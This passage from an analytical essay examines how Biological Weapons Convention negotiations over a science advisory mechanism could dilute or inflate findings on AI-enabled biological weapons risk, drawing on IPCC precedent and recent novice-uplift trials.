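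The larger body would be harder to satisfy. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence, as assumed earlier, a committee of 25 would pass about 78 percent of sentences without objection, but a Review Group of 150 would pass only about 22 percent. As with the IPCC, these figures show only the direction of the effect.

A smaller group of delegates reached a compromise the next day. CBW Events reports that the mechanism will submit its work "through the Review Group consistent with its terms of reference". The Review Group will report to the parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation of the five years' work. The compromise gave supporters of timely advice annual reports and gave Iran a role for the larger body. If the Review Group only forwards the committee's report, the text will depend on the committee's 25 members. If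 it can rewrite the report, every party's expert will have a chance to weaken it, and the process will be closer to IPCC approval, although experts rather than diplomats would make the changes.

Delegations also disagreed about how independent those experts should be, although they had long accepted that members would serve as individuals. Under the draft, each committee member would be asked to declare conflicts of interest. Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, explained that such declarations are routine in science. France warned that without clear language on independence, the experts' discussions might come to resemble the national statements in the negotiating room.

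Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, arguing that a government's nomination was the best guarantee of an expert's good faith and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block experts' work. India suggested making the declarations voluntary, but Panama thought that would undermine the mechanism. The chair kept asking whom to blame if an expert lied, the scientist or the country that appointed him. Nobody had a complete answer, though the United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the expert's membership.

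A declaration would show readers where a defence scientist worked, which could help them interpret a minority view, but it would not stop the scientist from protecting a national programme. Russia's position treats the state as answerable for the expert. An expert who sees the role that way is more likely to consult their government before agreeing to a sentence.

In February 2026, delegates agreed that the parties' regular contributions would pay for members of the Reporting Committee, according to CBW Events (2026). This may help more experts take part, since an expert from a poor country would not need a sponsor to attend. Under the 2025 draft, the two bodies would meet for only a few days a year, which makes IPCC-style all-night sessions less likely but leaves little time to resolve a serious disagreement.

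### The last five days

CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks. A week before the August meeting, ministers from the two countries had announced closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But the United States alone refused to join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the experts, and it objected to letting donors other than the treaty's parties contribute to a fund for international cooperation. The least willing party changed with the subject, which a theory based on one permanently reluctant state would not explain.

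Delegates settled some disputes quickly in smaller meetings. On 21 August, they accepted a text on the topics the Review Group would discuss, along with rules for filling vacancies on the Reporting Committee. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair asked delegations not to add new words and paragraphs to a compromise "as a Christmas tree". Chris Field had used the same image for the IPCC's overqualified sentences. Russia still reserved its position on giving the annual Meeting of States Parties any role in replacing committee members, and the delegates left that role out.

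*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also names the science mechanism as an area of measurable progress, but describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as deeply contested. VEREX recorded the same dispute in 1993. The Working Group has to adopt one report covering all its subjects, so a deadlock over transfers could also block the creation of the science mechanism, even if every delegation liked its design.

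The United Nations office that supports the treaty calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report by the end of the August session. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports this figure and adds that compromises tend to come only when time is very short. The percentage is a poor measure of how close the parties are to a deal, because the formally agreed paragraphs are provisional until delegates accept the whole report, and the remaining text includes the question of consensus, on which much of the rest depends.

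The draft's seventh and latest revision is dated 27 August 2026. The Working Group is due to hold its tenth and last session from 7 to 11 December, which leaves it five days of negotiation. If it adopts a report, the Review Conference in 2027 will still have to decide whether to create the mechanism. The chair has warned that the report may need to let that conference put decisions into effect immediately, because the following one is not due until 2032.

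Even a mechanism with independent authors could examine artificial intelligence only if governments put it on the agenda. There is an obvious reason to do so, since the chair opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. But under the October 2025 draft, the Review Conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, so a state that did not want an agreed finding on AI could object to the theme before experts began assessing it.

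## Whether dilution would be worse for AI-enabled biological weapons risk

BWC parties have no agreed assessment of AI, so any answer has to be inferred from how governments have behaved in related negotiations. Whether dilution would be worse probably depends on the finding. Governments would probably weaken a finding about what their own laboratories could do with AI more than they have weakened most climate findings. They would probably weaken a finding about untrained people working alone no more than a climate finding, and might even agree on a version stronger than the evidence supports.

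### What the parties have at stake

Several governments already hold public positions that a finding on AI could affect, including in a long-running dispute over trade. At the August 2026 session, according to NTI, some states prioritized access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others stressed their sovereign authority to restrict transfers that could add to weapons risks. If an assessment found that AI had made some ordinary laboratory equipment more useful to an attacker, exporters could cite the finding when they refused a sale. Importers would then have a reason to oppose the finding even if they thought it was true.

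Governments also disagree about how to investigate a suspected attack. The BWC has no inspectors, but the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation into the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the rules for such investigations in October 2026 (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). The core principles date from 1990, so there could be good technical reasons to review them. But if a review goes ahead, governments will probably treat any finding on whether investigators can recognise an AI-designed pathogen as an argument about what powers investigators need.

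Russia's allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine helped prevent agreement at the 2022 Review Conference. A finding that AI speeds up work on dangerous pathogens would give each side something new to allege about the other's laboratories. Governments also have reason to keep defensive research secret. A defence laboratory that studies how AI could help an attacker learns where its own country is vulnerable, and its government may prefer a vague finding to a precise one that prompts questions about those results.

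Countries with large AI companies have a different stake, because a finding about the most capable models is largely about the products of a few companies, most of them American. The United States declined to endorse the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although that report covers much more than biology. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in an online newsletter, reports that President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI system for verifying compliance with the BWC. A government with such a plan has a reason to want AI described as helping inspectors as well as attackers.

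Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK therefore has an interest both in being seen to take the risk seriously and in keeping good relations with the companies whose products create it. The first interest could lead its experts to stress the risk, and the second could lead them to play it down.

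The positions these governments have on record are about trade, investigations, industry and verification, so they don't show how any of the governments would respond to a sentence about uplift.

### Evidence that delegates cannot check

IPCC authors can resist pressure from a delegate by citing a published chapter and the studies behind it, but authors writing about AI and biological weapons would often have less to cite.

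AI companies hold some of the most relevant evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had detected and blocked several attempts by researchers to use its model, Claude, in ways connected to possible biological weapons research, according to Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026). Outside authors could cite Anthropic's description of the conversations, but without access to the company's records they could not easily check whether it had judged the researchers correctly.

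Some governments have evidence about AI-enabled biological weapons risk that others lack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for chemical and biological risks. AISI says in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that it shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. It also publishes some results, including that study, but a delegate from a country that doesn't receive the rest might have to take a key finding on trust. Intelligence agencies may know even more, and a government with secret evidence can block a finding, or press for a stronger one, without explaining why.

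Tests of the newest models also depend on their developers' cooperation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an unusually large test of a model that had not yet been released. It divided 527 red teams, which play the part of attackers, between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Another team could not have repeated the test at that stage unless the developer had given it access.

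Some evidence is too hazardous to publish in full, so scientists would have to leave out the details that best show why they are confident. A reluctant delegate could then complain that their claims lack support.

In the bargaining model, authors with thin evidence accept weaker wording. If one state insisted on the vaguest wording, authors with a solid chapter would rather drop the sentence, but authors who could not publish their best evidence might accept the vague version. Readers would then find a sentence on the subject and might not realise that anything was missing.

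How much this matters depends on the subject. Researchers have published good evidence on how AI affects novices, including a preregistered trial, and a delegate from any country can read it. Evidence is scarcest on secret state programmes and companies' unreleased models. Authors would therefore have the least evidence to defend their findings on the subjects where states have the most at stake.

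### Uncertain findings and implied accusations

Hai found that rival governments clashed less over uncertain climate findings, though the effect was small. This fits the idea that large emitters can join in weakening such findings. Powerful states would have many opportunities to do the same with findings on uplift, because the subject is unsettled. But the leading military powers may not share an interest in weak findings about biology, as large emitters do about climate.

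They have taken the same side on another question about AI and weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

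In November, a treaty conference on the same subject agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference decides by consensus, so any deal is likely to include only what every country will accept, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

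That dispute was about rules for weapons that several countries are building, and Underdal's law was designed for such cases. A finding about uplift would not require any country to give anything up. The vote is evidence that rival powers can share an interest in avoiding limits on military AI, but weak evidence that they would jointly resist a statement of fact.

Accusation is probably a greater obstacle than uncertainty. Burning coal is legal, and a chart of emissions by country draws on published statistics. A biological weapons programme is illegal under the BWC, so suggesting that a state is using AI in one amounts to alleging that it has broken the treaty. A government can accept a milder description of its emissions, but it is unlikely to accept even a mild description of a crime it denies, so its limit for such a sentence in the bargaining model is zero.

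Scientists can't always avoid the problem by sticking to facts. The requests Anthropic blocked included funding applications for research that gives pathogens new abilities, and projects on forms of bird flu that might spread more easily between mammals. Último Segundo reports that the company stressed that such research can serve medical prevention as well as military purposes. If an assessment accurately listed the countries where those researchers worked, many readers would still take it as a list of suspects.

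The Malone News essay goes further. It describes how AI could monitor biological research, then applies the methods to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which has been central to arguments over the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic. China might therefore read a sentence endorsing such methods in a BWC assessment as an endorsement of using them on the institute, whatever the assessment's authors intended.

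Authors could describe a capability, such as AI shortening a certain kind of research, without saying which countries have it. States accepted a similar limit when the seismic experts described what a monitoring network could detect but did not judge compliance. Readers would lose the comparison between countries, as they did when charts of emissions by country group were removed from the IPCC's 2014 summary. For a secret weapons programme, that comparison might be the most important part of the finding.

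### Reasons to expect no worse

A finding about lone attackers need not implicate any government. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned in October 2026 that AI could make existing biological weapons more dangerous or help new ones emerge, including in the hands of non-state actors. Infectious diseases can cross borders, so even governments that distrust each other have a common reason to learn how easily an individual could start an outbreak.

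They have acted on that interest before. In 2004, the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The vote suggests that governments can agree on some security subjects even when a single member could block the decision, although they can agree to stop a threat without agreeing on how large it is.

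The remedies may also cost less than cutting emissions. A climate finding can threaten a country's main export. Governments could respond to a finding that AI helps novices make biological weapons with safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which would affect far fewer businesses. This advantage shrinks if people use the finding to argue for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and xAI. A government that hosts such companies could find a sentence supporting a slowdown as unwelcome as an oil exporter finds one on fossil fuels.

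How hard governments fight over the evidence also depends on whether they expect a treaty to follow. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". If governments agree, the finding would be diluted less, partly because it would matter less without binding rules to follow from it.

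Finally, where scientists disagree about how much AI helps people develop biological weapons, an honest draft will contain hedges before any delegate sees it. A cautious BWC summary would therefore be weaker evidence of dilution than an equally cautious summary on whether humans are warming the climate.

### When governments have reason to exaggerate

A government that wants to accuse a rival or justify export controls may prefer a finding that is stronger than the evidence supports. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no such facilities. Powell was presenting his own government's case, and no other state had to approve his words.

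Careless repetition can also inflate claims. Frederico Meyer, who chairs the BWC Working Group, discussed Anthropic's blocked requests at a seminar in September 2026. ПРАЙМ's *Постпред Бразилии предупредил об угрозе создания биологического оружия* (2026), a Russian news agency report, quotes him as saying that the company had prevented several attempts "by artificial intelligence" to create biological weapons. The requests came from human researchers whose purposes may have been peaceful, but a delegate who read only the quotation would think an AI system had tried to build a weapon. The mistake may lie in the translation, and Meyer's main point, that AI could lower barriers to using biological knowledge, was more careful.

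Advocacy can overstate the evidence without being plainly false. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded American group of former officials, wrote that large language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". The statement appears in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, which followed a public meeting of the commission in June 2026. The claim is only about guidance, but readers could easily take it to mean that people who receive the guidance can carry out the engineering.

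Consensus lets a state block an accusation against it. A state can object to a sentence that it believes exaggerates the danger of its exports or research, and the authors can check the sentence against the evidence. Requiring consensus therefore probably makes a report more likely to understate or omit findings about states than to exaggerate them.

Government approval offers less protection against exaggeration when the exaggeration suits every government involved. Most governments could use an alarming finding about terrorists to justify wider surveillance or tighter control of laboratories, and no delegation would object on the terrorists' behalf. The nuclear experts of 1958 overstated what a monitoring system could do when both sides had reasons to want a positive answer. If BWC parties agreed on an unusually strong statement about lone attackers, their agreement would not by itself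 show that the statement was right.

### What the uplift evidence supports

The best available test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

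The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference of one person means very little, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had assumed beforehand that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

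The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the original. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 percent, which would be "likely" but not "very likely" on the IPCC's scale.

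People in the AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI probably did not have a large effect, but that only a larger sample could determine the exact size.

Results from computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests the novices did not make full use of them.

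One test developers use has 322 difficult questions about virology experiments. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. It also reports AISI's December 2025 finding that leading models could reliably write protocols for this kind of work. These scores measure knowledge and advice, whereas participants in the trial also had to recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

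The trial report warns that its result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and users are both improving. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) supports that warning. It examined the notebooks and AI conversations of participants attempting one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for that task, only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Wrong advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, may therefore have held the others back.

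Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift, but they did not test new participants in a laboratory. Better advice might help a great deal, or other parts of the work might prove just as hard.

Experts disagree about how hard those other parts are. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. But about 94 percent of the trial's participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers gave them a laboratory and materials. They worked with little guidance and a fixed deadline, limits that a determined attacker might not face. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the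 field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed.

### One sentence under three rules

A fair summary of the laboratory evidence might read: "Compared with internet search alone, AI models from mid-2025 likely helped novices somewhat with laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus (medium confidence), and newer models may help more (low confidence)." The larger effect on computer-based tasks would need a separate sentence.

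Each qualification in this sentence has a reason. "Compared with internet search alone" describes what the other group had, and "from mid-2025" shows that the models are old. "Likely" reflects the 85.5 percent probability, and "somewhat" reflects an estimate of 1.4 times with a wide interval. "Novices" limits the claim because the trial did not study trained biologists.

Delegates could ask for further changes. The same kind of request can correct the sentence or weaken it, depending on the evidence:

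| Requested change | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|
| Lower "medium confidence" to "low confidence" | A defensible correction, because the estimate comes from one trial and an unplanned analysis |
| Add "when researchers provided a laboratory and materials" | A warranted limit, because attackers would have to find their own |
| Replace "likely helped novices somewhat" with "did not significantly help novices" | Dilution, because many readers would take a result from a small trial as proof of no effect |
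| Delete "newer models may help more" | Dilution, because readers would lose the warning that the result may be out of date |
| Add "AI also has important peaceful uses in biology" | True, but it shifts attention from the finding |
| Replace "likely helped novices somewhat" with "raised success by 40 percent" | Inflation, because it hides the possibility of no benefit |

"Did not significantly help" is the most difficult case because it accurately describes the trial's main result, and a delegate could defend it by citing the paper. Statisticians call a difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but in ordinary English "significantly" means "by much". A reader who took it that way would miss that the trial had too few successes to detect even a fairly large benefit.

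Suppose three delegations want to change the sentence. The first represents a country with large AI companies and wants to delete the warning about newer models. The second represents a country that depends on imported laboratory equipment and wants to mention peaceful uses. The third believes that a rival is developing biological weapons and wants stronger language. These positions are invented, and the texts below are illustrations of how each rule could work, not forecasts.

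| Rule | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Governments approve each line | "Some studies suggest that AI could assist novices with certain laboratory tasks, although evidence remains limited, and AI also has important peaceful uses in biology." |
| Authors decide after governments comment | "Compared with internet search alone, AI models from mid-2025 likely helped novices somewhat with laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus, when researchers provided a laboratory and materials (low confidence). Newer models may help more (low confidence)." |
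| The chair compiles national views | "One state noted that a trial found no significant benefit. Another stressed the right to peaceful transfers. A third stated that AI had made novices four times as accurate and that hostile states were exploiting it." |

After line-by-line approval, every part of the sentence is true, and the authors could confirm that it is consistent with their report. But it omits the comparison, the date, the probability and the warning about newer models. The delegation that wanted stronger language has gained nothing, because the other delegations could veto that language. If the authors had refused the changes, the summary might have lost the sentence. A plenary could also improve the text. If the draft had omitted the words "compared with internet search alone", a confused delegate might well have asked what the comparison was.

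When authors have final say over the text, they can accept the limit on laboratories and materials, lower the confidence term, and refuse to delete the warning. They might still agree to too many changes. In Crippa and Bayer's experiment, IPCC authors agreed to soften invented statements about half the time, even though no government could force them to. If authors had a one-half chance of granting each of three requests to weaken the text, they would refuse all three only one time in eight. Real author teams would probably refuse more often, but they would still face some pressure without the veto.

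The compilation does not dilute any government's view, but it contains no agreed finding. The claim of no benefit comes from a laboratory study and the fourfold increase from a study done on a computer, and readers would have to discover that difference for themselves. The unsupported accusation appears beside these results as if it had equal support. Of the three rules, this one is the most open to exaggeration, because each government controls its own sentence.

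The mechanism in the BWC's October 2025 draft falls between line-by-line government approval and a report that needs only its authors' approval, because its independent experts would have to reach consensus among themselves. If one expert insisted on a vague sentence and the others gave way to save the report, the wording could end up the same as if governments had approved each line.

### Safeguards

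Letting the scientists set the confidence levels would protect the parts of a sentence that are easiest to bargain over, because no delegation could lower "medium" to "low" without persuading them. But in the example, the text from line-by-line approval contains no confidence term, and a rule that protected only existing terms would not have prevented this. Governments also resolved a 2007 dispute over "very high confidence" in an IPCC sentence by removing the words. A stronger rule would require a confidence term for every finding and let the scientists choose it.

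Authors would also need to explain when their confidence rests on evidence that they cannot publish. A short note could distinguish findings based on open trials from those based on company records. Readers still could not check the records, but they could discount the findings based on them if they distrusted the company, and delegates would have less reason to complain that the authors were hiding the basis for a claim.

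Recording dissent could preserve the full sentence. The warning about newer models would stay, with a footnote giving the objecting delegation's reasons. The rules would have to let delegations add their dissent to a finding without letting them use it as grounds for deleting the finding. The 2025 draft provides for minority views but does not settle that point.

Recording dissent in footnotes works less well for accusations. A state could use a footnote to repeat an allegation that the authors had rejected, and the accused state would then want its own footnote. Requiring scientific reasons would help, because the authors could exclude a dissent that cited no evidence. Governments may also avoid footnotes that identify them, which could discourage weak objections but also keep a small country from raising a good one.

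Publishing the drafts would let outsiders see what changed. In the example, a reader who compared the authors' draft with the approved line would notice that the warning about newer models had been removed. A delegation that expected such scrutiny might not ask for the deletion. Readers could also see whether a later version had exaggerated a finding, for example by changing "likely helped somewhat" to "raised success by 40 percent".

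BWC negotiators already publish much of this kind of record for their own work. CBW Events notes that the Working Group's web page carries successive revisions of its draft report. In the text, yellow marks wording that delegates have accepted informally, and green marks wording they have agreed in formal proceedings (CBW Events, *WG9*, 2026). But delegates spent much of the August session in small informal groups, so the revisions show what changed more clearly than who asked for the changes.

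A scientific draft on biological weapons would also need a safety review before release because, unlike the IPCC's drafts, it might contain details that could help someone cause harm. Hong and colleagues dealt with a similar risk by having an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts review their study and authorise its publication. A BWC body could do the same before releasing a draft, and record how many passages it withheld and on which subjects. Otherwise, a government that wanted to remove an awkward finding could call it hazardous, and outsiders could not tell a safety decision from a political one.
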